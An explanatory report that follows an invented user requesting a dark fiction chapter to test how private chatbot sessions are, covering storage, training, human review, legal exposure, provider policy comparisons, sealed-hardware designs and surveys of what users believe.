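# How private are private creative sessions with chatbots?

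## What "private use" means and where a chat is copied

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write fiction on request, and some users ask for dark fiction, meaning invented stories or role-play that depict violence, crime, cruelty or abuse. These users sometimes add that they won't show the text to anyone. Below, "private use" refers to that statement. But the model runs on computers belonging to a company, the provider, which stores the session as a transcript of the user's prompts and the model's replies.

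People often defend such requests by saying that a story with one reader is nobody else's business, so it matters how private that transcript is.

### One request, and the argument for granting it

Ruth, an invented user, is an adult with an ordinary consumer account whose settings she has never changed. One evening she asks a chatbot for a chapter narrated by someone who keeps a man locked in a cellar and torments him. She ends the prompt by saying that the chapter is just for her. The chatbot writes it, she reads it, and she closes the laptop.

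The argument for writing Ruth's chapter runs like this:

1. Only Ruth reads the text.
2. So the text affects only Ruth.
3. Ruth wants it.
4. So refusing makes Ruth worse off and protects nobody.

The self-regarding argument takes its name from John Stuart Mill's idea of a self-regarding act, which affects only the person who does it, or affects others only with their free consent. In economic terms, writing the chapter would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This report tests the argument in full later.

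The evidence below tests premise 1, that only Ruth reads the text, which is the argument's only support for premise 2. Ruth's assurance that she won't pass the chapter on supports premise 1 less than it might seem to. Even if she is sincere, it concerns only her own future conduct. She has not changed a setting, and the assurance goes into the transcript with everything else.

### Three things "private" can mean

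Someone who calls a chat private may mean that nobody else reads it, that nobody can tell whose it is, or that it affects nobody else. In practice, a chat can be private in one of these senses but not in another.

A stranger can read a chat without knowing who wrote it. In December 2025, in a copyright case against OpenAI, a Manhattan federal court ordered the company to give the other side's lawyers twenty million of its users' chats, as the legal scholar Theodore Christakis recounts in *Governments, Courts, and the Battle Over Your Chatbot Conversations* (2026). The chats were first de-identified, meaning that names and other identifiers were removed. If Ruth's chapter were among them, a lawyer could read every line without knowing she wrote it, though the setting might identify her if she had used her own street.

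For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened test accounts on 20 chatbot websites, typed one prompt into each and recorded what the sites sent to other companies. Character.AI, a service for role-play with invented characters, sent the account's email address to two outside firms that handle error reports and feature tests. The researchers did not find the site sending the prompt to other companies. Those firms could therefore learn that a particular person uses a role-play service without seeing any of the role-play.

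Training on a chat may affect other people even if nobody reads the text or can tell who wrote it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) found that all six developers it studied use chat inputs and outputs to train their systems. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details first. If Ruth's chapter went through that process and into training, it would become a tiny part of what shapes the model's replies to everyone else, even if no employee ever looked at it. Experiments would be needed to show whether one chapter, or ten thousand like it, makes a measurable difference, but the possibility is enough to show that premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 by itself. De-identification hides whose text it is but does not limit who reads it or whom it affects.

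### From the keyboard to the backup

Ruth's own device holds the copy she is least likely to think about. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write an email in the name of a made-up bank, removed the app, and searched the same PC for traces with widely available tools. The email was still in the computer's working memory if nobody had restarted the machine, and the team also recovered chat history from images of the disk. They did not test an encrypted drive, which would have made recovery harder. Phones can hold copies too. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues examined six AI companion apps with over 25 million combined downloads and extracted, among other things, plain-text logs of conversations.

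On some sites, another company gets a copy while Ruth is still typing. Four of the 20 chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested use a Microsoft session-replay tool, which records the user's view of the page so that the site's owner can study how people use it. On three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn), the tool received the prompt word for word and readable parts of the reply, including several sentences of role-play on SeaArt. Claude and Manus leaked less, passing on the chat's title, which contained a keyword from the prompt, though a title like "Cellar captive chapter" would reveal the genre. The test used one prompt, about pregnancy tests, in a browser without tracking protection, so it is better evidence of what these sites can send than of what they send in every session. The researchers saw neither text nor identity reach an outside company in the private modes that some of the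 sites offer.

The provider stores the chapter in Ruth's account history, the list of past chats she can scroll through. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a regular chat stays there until the user deletes it, whether or not it is archived. If Ruth has also saved the chapter as a file, deleting the chat does not delete the file. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons, and its promise to erase deleted chats does not cover one that it has already de-identified and detached from the account.

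Ruth can see her chat history, but OpenAI may keep other copies of her chats. A temporary chat, for example, doesn't appear in the history unless the user saves it, yet OpenAI may keep a copy for safety purposes. OpenAI's documentation for software developers distinguishes the data a feature needs in order to work from "abuse monitoring logs", which can contain prompts, replies and the results of automated checks, though this documentation does not apply to the consumer app Ruth uses. OpenAI also stores content with outside service providers and may send them selected portions for labelling and safety work. How long each copy lasts depends on the chatbot provider and the setting.

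A chat can leave more data than the story itself. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) says interaction data includes the timestamps, the IP address, any safety signals attached to the chat, and the facts and inferred preferences that a chatbot's memory feature keeps about a user. A note that Ruth likes captivity stories could therefore be stored separately from the story.

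Those safety signals come from classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text belongs to a category the provider wants to catch. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that look for signs of policy violations or harmful activity, and it lists fiction among the ways people talk about violence. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to tell these ways apart. A chapter about a man in a cellar could still be flagged, which would send the conversation to further checks, and outsiders cannot work out how likely that is. A classifier's scan is not reading in the sense of premise 1, because no person learns anything from it, but it helps determine whether a person will read the text. The scan can also leave a lasting record of its own. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) points out that Anthropic may keep the score longer than the flagged text.

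If Ruth's chapter is flagged, a human reviewer may read it. OpenAI's reviewers assess flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, so they may also read Ruth's other chats. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act against the account or refer the case for closer investigation. Even without a flag, authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may open chats to answer a support request, to deal with a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models.

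Ruth has not opted out, so her transcript may also be used for training. All five services that Christakis compared in February 2026 train on consumer chats by default. Opting out helps, but Mireshghallah and Li report that at OpenAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the entire conversation available for training even when the user has turned training off. Ruth might click thumbs-up just because she liked the chapter.

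There is less information about backups. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google can keep encrypted backups for some time after a user deletes a chat. OpenAI mentions backups only in connection with files in organisations' workspaces, so Ruth's case remains unclear.

Finally, Ruth may make copies herself by pasting the chapter into a notes app, taking a screenshot, creating a shared link (a web address that opens a copy of the conversation) or exporting her data. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues examined a ChatGPT export and found prompts, metadata and information about the user in files that anyone with the folder can open.

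Premise 1 could mean that nobody else *can* read the chapter, or that nobody else *will*. The first is false for an account like Ruth's, since the provider's authorised staff can read it. The second may well be true of her chapter and of most others, but that depends on how often people read the various copies.

### A diary, and a model at home

The digital-rights group EFF likens a chat thread to a handwritten diary and argues that the police should need a warrant to read one. The comparison seems right to me about contents, since chats can hold the kind of personal material people once wrote down only for themselves, but it fails about storage. Had Ruth written her chapter in a notebook, there would be one copy, in her own house. A nosy relative, a burglar or a police officer with a warrant could find it, but no company would keep a duplicate, run a program to score it or train a model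 on it.

A model that runs on Ruth's own computer comes much closer to the notebook. No provider handles her prompts, so they don't enter a provider's log, review queue or training set. How much stays on her computer depends on the program. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten scripted prompts through three popular tools on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched the disks. LM Studio had kept every prompt and reply with timestamps, so Ruth would have a dated record of her session without meaning to keep one. Ollama had kept the prompts typed at its command line but not the replies. Murtuza recovered no prompts from the disk after using llama.cpp in its interactive mode, so Ruth's chapter would leave less behind than it would in a paper notebook. To recover the prompts, an investigator would have had to capture the computer's memory while the program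 was running.

Some arrangements fall in between. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes AI chats inside hardware built so that Meta cannot read them. Christakis calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality by design rather than by promise. OpenAI keeps some business customers' encrypted logs out of human review unless the law requires otherwise. If Ruth typed the same chapter, with the same assurance, into each of these systems, premise 1 would be nearly true in some and clearly doubtful in others.

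### Who opens the copies

An exposure channel is a way for someone other than the user to read a transcript or be affected by it. Grouping the channels by who creates them makes it easier to see what would close each one.

| Who opens it | Exposure channels | Copies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Shared link, screenshot, pasted or exported text, a device left unlocked | Account history, the user's own copies |
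| The provider | Human review, training, tracking tools on its website, referral to the police | Provider's log, flags and scores, training set, text on the page |
| A court or the state | Warrant or subpoena, discovery in a lawsuit, search of a device | Whatever the provider or the user still holds |
| A thief | Stolen password, breach of the provider's systems, stolen device | Account history, provider's stores, device |

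Ruth controls the user's row almost completely, and her promise to show the chapter to nobody covers most of it. She has some influence over the provider's row through her settings and her choice of product. Referral, a provider's decision to report a user to the police, belongs in the provider's row because no court compels it. Christakis notes that the criteria for referral, the number of referrals and their error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

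Her intentions count for very little in court. A transcript has none of the legal protection that the same words would have in a doctor's or lawyer's office. In August 2026, TechSpot reported on a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. That is few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but the review counts only cases that the reporters could find. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand records, need not go through the provider. It can allow broad searches of the devices of the people involved, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. Deleting the chat from the account would not necessarily remove the copy on the laptop.

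A thief may need only a password to read someone's private chats. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details that turned up on dark-web markets, and a working login gives access to the account's whole history.

One channel can also lead to another. If Ruth broke her promise and sent a friend a shared link, the friend could report the chapter. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports among the ways the company finds content that breaks its rules. OpenAI could then review the chapter and, in a rare case, refer it to the police, who might seek a warrant for the rest of her chats.

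## What providers' documents say about storage, training and human review

A provider's storage rules matter outside the company because courts and thieves can take only what it has kept. Ruth could look up those rules, though it would take her a while. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a paper by Stanford researchers, had to draw on a privacy policy, an addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions to establish how OpenAI handles chats.

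### Two studies of the small print

Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and three colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six American companies that by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened new accounts to collect anything else a user would see while signing up or changing settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law, and a colleague checked each person's coding.

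The researchers' main result is that all six companies train on chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the other five because Amazon's written policies don't mention chat training. The researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, where Amazon tells users that it may review and keep their interactions to improve its AI models. Their own summary table marks Amazon as "Not Specified". Companies usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless those customers opt in.

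The same table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but that label covers different arrangements. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, whereas Meta wrote that it keeps information for as long as it needs it, without giving a date.

The first part of a two-part study by Christakis, published in March 2026, compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It excludes Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot because both sit inside larger products with their own data flows. Christakis read policies and help pages, and also captured the settings screens and warnings that users saw between 1 and 23 February 2026, since some of the most important details appear only there. Where a company's documents were unclear, Christakis reported that as a finding rather than guessing. DeepSeek, for instance, mentions a right to opt out of training but does not clearly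 say where to find the setting.

Christakis found that all five companies reserve the right to let people read consumer chats. Google is the most direct, telling Gemini users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". OpenAI gives similar advice, but in a help article that few people will open before they start typing. All five promise not to sell chats, but that promise does not cover the contractors and hosting firms that handle chats for them, and users usually cannot find out which of these can see the text.

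The two studies both cover Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they agree about default training at all three. Because both teams relied on what the companies had published, their agreement is good evidence that they read the documents correctly, but it doesn't verify that the companies do what the documents say.

The second part of the study, from June 2026, covers how transcripts leave the provider through police referrals, government demands, lawsuits and data breaches. Christakis concludes that the features that make a chatbot useful, such as saved history and memory, also make the record easier to search, demand or steal. Ruth's saved chat history lets her write chapter two tomorrow, but it also means a court could order the provider to hand over chapter one.

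### The rules at five services

Companies revise these rules often, so the table below gives a date for each service. Anthropic, for example, did not train on ordinary consumer chats until it changed its terms in autumn 2025. It gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow training (Anthropic, 2025). The ChatGPT and Claude columns draw on the companies' current help pages, chiefly OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The information in the other columns is older, and the Meta AI column is old enough to treat with some caution.

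| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 | Christakis, February 2026 | Christakis, February 2026 | *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, May 2025 |
| Training by default | Yes | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | A setting; chat history stays | A setting; chat history stays | Turning off "Keep Activity", which also stops chats from being saved | A setting on X and another on grok.com | No clear route |
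| Storage after the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers have seen survive deletion | About 30 days, with exceptions | As long as Meta needs the information |
| Storage of reviewed or flagged chats | No fixed limit for banned content | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years | No separate period disclosed | Not specified |
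| Who may read | Authorised staff and contractors | A small number of training staff; safety staff for flagged chats | Human reviewers | Authorised personnel | Contract workers, according to press interviews |
| What a temporary chat changes | No history, new memories, training or ads; a copy for up to 30 days | No history, memory or training; a copy for 30 days | No training | No history or training; deletion within about 30 days, with exceptions | Not covered |

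The exceptions to the 30-day rule matter more than the limit itself. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company keep deleted material longer for legal reasons, such as a court order, or if it has banned the content or the account for breaking its rules. The company can also keep de-identified chats longer if the user allows training. Ruth does, so deleting her chats protects her less than it would if she had opted out.

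In the same policy, OpenAI reserves the right to share a user's information with the authorities, other companies in the industry or other third parties on several grounds, including if it decides "in our sole discretion" that the user has broken its terms. A breach of the terms need not be a crime, so this goes well beyond obeying a warrant.

Since January 2026, the terms of X, the social network through which many people use Grok, have counted prompts and outputs as user content. The terms give X a licence to use that content "for any purpose", including training. Christakis points out that such a broad licence appears to undercut the opt-out X offers in its settings.

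### Settings that do less than they seem to

At OpenAI and at xAI, the company behind Grok, giving a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the whole conversation for training, even if the user has turned training off. A rating on the last paragraph of a forty-page thread would cover all forty pages. xAI explains this on a help page, but not on the screen where users opt out. Anthropic handles ratings a little differently. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, it stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID, and may train on it.

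Providers also differ on whether opting out covers old chats. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after the user opts out. Anthropic stops using earlier chats as well, though it cannot remove them from models it has already trained or training runs already under way.

At some companies, a user's choice about training also affects how chats are stored. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years if the user allows training. When Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting is on, Google saves the user's chats and may train on them. If the user turns it off, Google holds each chat for up to 72 hours and the user loses the history, which makes it hard to work on a long project such as a novel. Christakis recommends separating the two choices. OpenAI does this by letting ChatGPT users keep their history when they turn training off.

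For a writer of dark fiction, the rules on flagged chats probably matter most. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If Ruth's chapter drew a flag in December 2026, the text could remain until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. The automated flag triggers the longer retention before any person has decided whether the chapter broke a rule. Anthropic mentions no shorter period for mistaken flags.

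Anthropic may also use flagged chats to train the models its safety team uses, even when the user has opted out of ordinary training. A sensible reason for this is that a classifier needs examples of fiction to learn not to mistake it for a threat. But this makes the opt-out weakest for the text a user might most want to keep out of training.

### A story that turns up again

Memory features can carry part of a story into later sessions. ChatGPT has saved memories, which stay until the user deletes them, and a separate feature that, according to OpenAI, may bring relevant information from past conversations into new ones. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a saved memory fully, OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any file or connected app that contains it. The company may then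 keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

Suppose ChatGPT has saved a note that Ruth likes stories about captives. She deletes the chapter and forgets about it. A month later her sister borrows the laptop and asks for a bedtime story for her son, and the reply puts the dragon's prisoner in a locked cellar, "since you enjoy captivity stories". The sister has now learned something Ruth meant to keep private, without reading the chapter and without the company doing anything beyond supplying the feature.

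Turning memory off does not remove every link between sessions. With advice from psychiatrists and psychologists, OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" so that ChatGPT can recognise signs of possible harmful intent across several conversations. It says it uses them only in rare, high-risk situations. The system has to distinguish violent passages in fiction from signs of real intent, even though it isn't aimed at novelists.

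A provider may also use chats to choose ads. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and may show them to users of its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system considers the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, may also draw on past chats and memories. OpenAI gives advertisers total views and clicks but does not show them the chats.

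Ruth would probably see no ad beneath her chapter. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rules out ads beside graphic depictions of violence or torture, and a fictional framing does not automatically make a conversation eligible. But to apply this rule, OpenAI's systems must assess what the chapter contains. The rule also governs only where an ad appears, so with personalisation on, a memory that Ruth likes crime fiction could in principle influence an ad she sees the next day while planning dinner.

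Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude remains free of ads. That statement describes current practice and is not a lasting commitment. Christakis recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, and that the company announced a test of ads twenty months later.

### Ruth's chapter on ChatGPT and on Claude

If Ruth uses the free version of ChatGPT in the United States with the default settings, the chapter stays in her history and OpenAI may train on it. Personalisation was on by default when the Stanford team checked in 2025, so a detail from the chapter may surface in a later chat. If Ruth deletes the chapter, it disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI schedules its own copy for deletion within 30 days, subject to the exceptions above.

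To get the strictest session ChatGPT offers, Ruth would turn off the setting called "Improve the model for everyone", open a temporary chat, and select "Unpersonalized" before typing anything. The last step is easy to miss. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that without it, a temporary chat can use existing memories, and the user can't change this once the conversation has begun. She would also avoid custom versions of ChatGPT that pass data to outside services, because those services may keep the data longer than 30 days and use it for their own purposes.

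To keep a chat temporary, a writer would have to avoid saving it when her chapter is finished, because saving turns it into a regular chat under her ordinary settings. She would also do well not to rate responses with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, because OpenAI does not specify in its articles on temporary chats and data controls whether a rating can allow a temporary chat to be used for training.

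As a result, Ruth's chapter doesn't appear in her history, create a memory, attract ads or get used for training. But OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons, and authorised people may read it if they are investigating abuse.

Anthropic asks new Claude users at sign-up whether their chats may be used for training, so Ruth would have seen the question. If she clicked past it and left training on, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of the chapter for up to five years. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that the company detaches chats from the user's ID before any review and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive details. If Ruth had set the story in her own street, her privacy would depend on those tools working well. If she deleted the chapter the next morning, Anthropic would remove it from her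 history immediately and from its storage within 30 days, and would not use it to train future models.

Her strictest option on Claude takes fewer steps. She turns off training, clicks the ghost icon to start an incognito chat, and again avoids the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the chat stays out of her history, Claude doesn't consult or add to its memory, and Anthropic keeps a copy for 30 days by default. Claude can still see her profile preferences, including any mention there that she is working on a kidnapping novel. She cannot save the chat afterwards, even by accident.

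With the strict settings, both services keep a copy of Ruth's chapter for about a month, and staff can access it in some circumstances. The services differ more if a classifier flags the chapter. Anthropic's limits of two and seven years apply to any flagged chat, and the company lists no exception for incognito chats. Those periods are long, but OpenAI gives no end date for content it has banned.

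Even with either company's strictest setting, someone else could still read the chapter, though for a shorter time and for fewer reasons. This is a real gain for a writer who worries about a contractor picking her chapter out of a training sample, but it does much less for one whose fiction is likely to set off a classifier.

### Systems that keep the provider out

So far Ruth has had to trust a company that is able to read her chapter. Some systems take that ability away.

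The simplest option is to run a model on her own computer, where no provider handles her prompts. Christakis notes that local models are usually smaller and less capable than those companies run, often lack memory and web access, and need suitable hardware and some technical skill. The missing features hardly matter for one chapter of fiction, though the quality of the prose might. She can find and destroy any copies left on her disk, like those Murtuza recovered.

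Sealed hardware is meant to let a company run a large model on its own computers without being able to see the text. Apple introduced such a system for its AI features in 2024. Meta introduced one in 2025 that lets WhatsApp users apply AI tools to their messages, and since 13 May 2026 people have been able to hold whole conversations with Meta AI this way.

Such systems rely on processors that can isolate and encrypt part of a server's memory. The program running there can work with the text, but the server's owner sees only encrypted data. Ruth's phone needs to check remotely that the memory is protected and that the right program is running in it, using a technique called remote attestation.

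When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single line of the code. The processor then signs the fingerprint and a public encryption key, using a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip. The private half of the encryption key exists only inside the fenced area. Ruth's phone receives this signed statement and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a published list of approved programs. If both match, the phone encrypts her prompt with the public key and sends it.

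If an employee swapped in a version of the program that secretly saved every prompt to a log, that version would have a different fingerprint. Ruth's phone would find no match on the list and would not send anything. With only an ordinary privacy policy, she would see no sign of the swap.

The check has limits. A matching fingerprint proves which program is running, but Ruth still needs someone competent to have read that program and found no leaks. She also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the processor could let someone read her messages. The company may still be able to tell that she used the service, and when, depending on how it routes her messages. The finished chapter is also stored in readable form on her phone, which the server's sealed hardware doesn't protect.

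Christakis raises a more basic objection to Meta's new mode, which is that a company that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. If someone described a real man in a real cellar, no reviewer could notice. The design that protects Ruth's fiction would also protect that person's account, and better encryption cannot separate the two. Messaging services have argued with governments about this for years, but with a chatbot, the provider's own system writes half of the conversation.

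Before Meta launched its mode, Christakis had proposed a similar one called Sealed Mode. Providers would offer a clearly labelled space for especially sensitive conversations, with health as the main example. They would not train on these chats, show ads beside them or pick them at random for review. They would keep the chats only briefly and use encryption or sealed hardware to restrict what their own staff could see. Unlike a temporary chat, the space could store useful facts, such as a user's allergies, in a profile used only there.

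Christakis expects the objection that people would use such a space for abusive or illegal material, and proposes limiting it by topic. A sealed health chat would refuse or redirect requests about anything else. Automated checks would continue inside it, and a severe warning sign could still lead to human review. The topic limit makes the proposal easier to defend, but it would exclude Ruth, because her chapter isn't a medical question and a torture scene is close to what the limit is meant to keep out. Christakis would extend the idea to legal advice and other conversations where exposure does severe harm. Dark fiction could qualify for some writers, though a provider would have to accept the risk that the limit was meant to avoid.

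### What companies allow and what they do

A company that says it "may" review chats could be reading one in ten or one in ten million. The Stanford team takes such wording to mean that the company does review chats, unless it explicitly rules the practice out. That is a prudent assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it is weak evidence of how often review happens. Christakis does not claim to have audited the companies' systems. OpenAI says in an article that it monitors and logs all access to user content, so it could presumably count how many chats its staff open, but it gives no figure there.

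The documents are better evidence where a company rules something out. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that doesn't follow its own privacy notice. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to keep a plain promise, such as not training on temporary or incognito chats. Outsiders still can't verify that the companies keep such a promise, and broad exceptions would weaken it.

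Ruth might ask the chatbot itself. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five services how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, deleting the conversation or disguising the details. Christakis does not use the answers as evidence of what the companies do, because chatbots can be wrong about their own makers' practices.

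Ruth also would not normally find out if somebody had read her chapter. If a reviewer opened it, saw that it was fiction and closed it again, nothing on her screen would show it. Christakis recommends that providers tell users when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, or at least give them a log of the kinds of access.

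## What users believe about who can read their chats

Ruth typed that the chapter was just for her. She may have believed that nobody at the company could open it, or she may have known that somebody could and not minded.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports a study of ten computer science students who worked with a replica of ChatGPT between March and June 2025. The students summarised emails, searched contracts and thought aloud, without knowing that the study was about privacy. Their material contained names, addresses and social security numbers, which the researchers encouraged them to treat as real. Eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted most of the material into the chatbot. Another removed a few details but later stopped doing so, and the last barely used the chatbot. Nobody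 looked for the privacy settings, which were behind the profile icon, as in the real ChatGPT.

These were people who might build chatbots one day. They may not have known what happens to pasted text, may not have cared, or may just have been busy with the task. It is hard to tell which from watching them, so it helps to look at what users know and care about before returning to what they do.

### What users know

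*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) states in its abstract that 76% of participants lacked an understanding of the basics of privacy risks, but its results don't show where that figure comes from. The study had 41 participants, mostly from university computer science. When asked which of three risks they knew about (giving away identifying details, being recognisable from their writing style, and having their personality profiled), 71% picked at least two, which hardly suggests general ignorance. Their answers were vaguer when an open question asked why chatbots might pose a privacy risk. Only 11 people mentioned that chatbots store and use what users type, and few could name a consequence.

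*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) asked more directly about who can read a chat. It surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. For each of ten situations, participants said whether they had heard of it, whether they thought it possible and how much it concerned them. The table gives six of the ten, as percentages of all participants.

| Situation | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Quite or very concerned |
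|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76 | 99 | 9 |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 40 | 91 | 25 |
| The authorities use chats as evidence | 46 | 93 | 29 |
| A cyberattack leaks chats, names and email addresses | 52 | 94 | 63 |
| Advertisers buy health insights drawn from chats | 39 | 92 | 52 |
| Credit agencies buy financial predictions drawn from chats | 20 | 80 | 59 |

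Nearly all participants found it plausible that staff read chats once the researchers suggested it, but the idea was new to most of them. The 40% figure is therefore a better guide than the 91% to what someone like Ruth has in mind while typing.

About 76% of participants also thought that deleting their chats would erase them immediately and permanently, but providers may keep deleted chats for a month or longer. Over a third believed that opting out of training would also remove what a model had already learned from their chats.

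Fewer people knew about training in an earlier and larger UK survey. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 adults who used chatbots at least weekly. In it, 36% knew that their data could help train a model, and 77% were unsure whether they could opt out. The wording may explain part of the difference. Malki and colleagues suspect that their participants took "training" to mean improving an app in some general way. If so, the 76% in the table overstates how many people knew about model training.

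For its *Survey*, DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 adults in the United States in June 2026. A quarter knew that the authorities can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how chats are stored, reviewed and disclosed, including that employees can review them. DuckDuckGo sells access to a private chatbot service, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The sample included people who don't use AI, but a third of active users also knew none of the six facts. The company set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the results.

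Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, most of whom didn't know they could opt out of training. In the later survey by Malki and colleagues, 29% knew, but the two samples are too different to show whether awareness is growing. Zhang and colleagues also studied 200 real conversations from a collection made through ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing chats. They point out that people who used it may not have expected a public website to display what they shared. If so, even people who chose to share their chats misjudged who could read them.

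### What users say they care about

Users can be unsure who is allowed to read their chats and still not trust the company to keep them private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private.

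The same team gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which an organisation obtained their ChatGPT history. The scenarios differed in the recipient, its location, its purpose, what it received, whether the user had agreed, and whether names and personal details had been removed. Participants objected less when they had given informed consent or when the data was anonymous. Whether the chats went to a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference.

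In the survey by Malki and colleagues, only a quarter of respondents were quite or very concerned about staff reading their chats, far fewer than were concerned about a leak or about sales to credit agencies. The researchers suggest that people mind a reputable company looking at their data less than they mind its reuse for profit. That seems plausible for chats about a budget or a cover letter. Writers of dark fiction might rank the risks differently, because a credit agency has little use for their stories, while a human reviewer could form an opinion of the person who asked for them.

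The questions in national polls are broader. About half of US adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's finding that 71% expect AI to make personal data less secure. Pew's latest survey reached 5,119 adults in February 2026, though some of the attitude questions date from earlier rounds. The 71% figure is about AI in general, so someone could give that answer while thinking of hackers or facial recognition and still assume that nobody reads their chats.

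People may also have different readers in mind when they call a chat private. Some LGBTQ+ respondents in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) liked chatbots because using them felt more private than talking to a person. They were thinking about friends, family or anyone else who might judge them. Others would not tell a chatbot their orientation or gender identity because they feared who might get hold of the stored chat. Ruth's "just for me" could easily come from the first kind of worry, in which case she may not have thought about the provider.

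### What users do

Researchers call the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behavior the privacy paradox, and it is clear among chatbot users. Of the ChatGPT users who rated their chats that sensitive, 47% told Tran and colleagues that they discussed health with it, and 35% their finances. In DuckDuckGo's poll, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors.

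Users take few precautions. Malki and colleagues listed eight, such as deleting chats, removing sensitive details from prompts and signing up under a pseudonym, and participants had tried an average of 1.4 of them. Only 15 of the 211 participants had opted out of training, although 61 knew that they could, so at least three-quarters of those who knew had not opted out.

One explanation is that they had weighed the loss of privacy and accepted it. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt they could not both protect their privacy and get what they wanted from ChatGPT. Others may have given up on protecting it. A participant in the UK survey thought avoiding the app would not help because "you're still hoovered up as a data point".

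The students who pasted in social security numbers point to a simpler explanation, since their carelessness probably owed more to inattention than to a settled view that privacy didn't matter. Several of them changed their behaviour within days, when Hadi Nezhad and colleagues added a panel in a second session. The panel appeared when a student tried to send personal details, offered to disguise them, and showed the settings for training and memory. Eight of the ten students now noticed those settings, and five used at least one. Another said she would opt out, but decided to leave training on after reading the description, which matched ChatGPT's own. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, and the students knew that a researcher was recording them.

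Chatting itself may also make people more open. Ive and colleagues asked participants about pets, graduations and morning routines, once in an online form and once in a chat. People volunteered more information in the chat, even though the researchers had promised to anonymise both.

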